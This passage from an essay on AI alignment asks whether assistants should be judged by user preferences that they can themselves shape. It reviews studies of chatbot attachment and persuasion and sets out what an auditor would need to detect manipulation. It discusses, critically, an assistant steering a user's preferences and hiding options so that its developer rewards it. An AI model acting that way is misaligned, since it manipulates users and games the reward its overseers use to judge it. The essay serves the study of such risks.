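A month of personal conversation with a model that had not been told to promote itself made people more willing to confide in it and less willing to confide in other people. The comparison with non-personal topics suggests that what people discussed caused the shift, not just the daily use. The study relied on what people said they would do, measured it at the end of the month, and excluded more than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled, mostly for missing tasks or surveys.

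The change may be a reasonable response to experience, if people have learned that a chatbot can be helpful. It may also be a loss, if they now talk less to friends. A developer who counts willingness to return as success would score both cases the same way.

Shi and colleagues also ran laboratory experiments in which people described an emotional experience for five minutes to either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. At the start, about 68% of the AI group and about 62% of the other group had wanted an AI, so the share barely changed in the first group and fell in the second. The questions before and after weren't identical, but most of the gap seems to come from people who talked to a stranger and liked it more than they expected, rather than from talking to an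 AI making people want AI more.

Users can also come to want an assistant more while liking it less. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted a model's internal activity to make its behaviour more or less relationship-seeking. In a four-week trial with 2,028 British adults, the friendlier versions at first scored 11 points higher than the colder ones for engagement on a 100-point scale, but only 4 points higher by the twentieth session. Yet users of the friendlier versions felt sadder when conversations ended, and this difference grew. The month of use had no discernible benefit for psychological or social health. Training on first impressions would therefore overrate the friendlier versions, and training on users' wish to continue would reward attachment that had no measurable benefit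 for them.

A persona state doesn't seem to add much to these effects. Kirk and colleagues found that access to earlier chats made no difference to how appealing the model was. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a model about their relationships on five days. The model had notes on earlier conversations for some people, a profile from a survey for others, and neither for the rest. People grew closer to the model at about the same rate in all three groups. Five days or four weeks is short compared with the months over which an assistant builds up a record of Ana, so the effect of a long record remains unclear.

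### Whether preferences are the wrong target

If an assistant can change the preferences that determine its score, we could score it by something it can't change so easily. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences were never the right target. People construct them from values and reasons, often for one particular choice, so a preference is only evidence of what matters to someone. Once preferences change or conflict across situations, it is unclear what matching them would mean. The standard theory of rational choice doesn't help, because it requires preferences to be consistent but doesn't specify which ones are acceptable.

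One proposal is that an AI system should meet the standards of its social role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. A general assistant should be a good assistant, much as an accountant should be a good accountant. Training may already be closer to this than it appears. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) summarises the argument that people who compare two answers for a developer are judging which is the better answer of its kind, rather than revealing what the eventual users want.

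A role standard would prevent the assistant from improving its score by changing an individual user's preferences. "Mention charges that could cost the client money" stays the same however much Ana comes to enjoy six-line answers. A standard can also cover the influence itself, for example by forbidding an adviser to make clients dependent.

A defender of preferences can reply that judging an assistant by its role still depends on the user's preferences. A good assistant gives Ana answers of a length that suits her, so we have to decide whether to go by what she prefers when tired or when rested. "Respect the client's considered wishes" is a sound professional standard, but it gives no way to tell considered wishes from passing ones. Letting other people's idea of a good assistant override what Ana wants also risks paternalism.

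Standards can change too. After five days of conversation, participants in Akbulut and colleagues' study found it more acceptable for people to seek advice, care and friendship from chatbots, and to share intimate information with them. The study had no comparison group that didn't use a chatbot, so part of the change may come from repeating the questions. But if ordinary use changes what people think an assistant should do, the people who negotiate the standards will already have been influenced by the systems they are judging.

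Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal still has an advantage, because an assistant can change one user's tastes much faster than it can change a society's idea of good advice. Role standards seem best suited to setting limits, such as which facts an answer must include and which methods of persuasion the assistant may not use. Within those limits, Ana's preferences remain the best guide to what she should get.

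### What an auditor would need

To tell welcome change from manipulation, an auditor would first have to establish that the assistant changed people at all. This needs a comparison group, such as randomly chosen users with a different version, which an auditor looking at Ana alone would not have. It also needs many users. Velez and colleagues had 2,566 final responses and could only just distinguish their small effect from zero.

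The auditor would also need a standard for good influence. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, take theirs from deliberative polls, in which a representative group of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it and questions experts. They had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six models. Most discussed policy proposals from earlier polls, while a control group discussed travel. Across 65 proposals, opinions tended to move in the same direction as they had in the polls. But an audit based only on average opinions would miss that the polls had brought opinions closer together, while their spread grew slightly after the conversations with models.

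Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that two processes can move people in the same direction by different means, and that a model might inform people better than a deliberative poll does. There are also no deliberative polls on most of the preferences a personal assistant influences, such as how long answers about mortgages should be, so the auditor would have to examine how those preferences changed.

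Velez and colleagues point out that hidden persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders can send it the same questions over time and compare the answers. With a personal assistant, they would also need the persona states, because Ana and Ben may get different answers for good reasons. They would have to check for omissions as well as falsehoods. They would also need to know what the developer rewards, because they can't tell from transcripts alone whether the assistant's score rises when users change.

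Finally, the auditor should ask users what kinds of influence they accept before the influence begins. Carroll and colleagues note that their model has no direct way to express such preferences. Diana could agree on a good day that her trainer may nudge her when she is tired, while usual Bob would refuse to let anyone turn him into a believer. Their answers would differ even though their ratings are identical. Asking again afterwards, once users know how the change came about, would be a better test than reflective endorsement, because users who approved only because they didn't know would stop approving. It wouldn't catch every case, since Bob the believer might approve even then.

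Suppose that by December Ana prefers six-line answers, after her assistant has sent her little else for months. The change looks welcome if the short answers mentioned the early-repayment charge, she could always open the full explanation with one tap, and she still prefers brevity after a few weeks of getting both. It looks like manipulation if the assistant stopped offering the long version, or made it tedious, while its developer was rewarding it for answers that cost less to produce.
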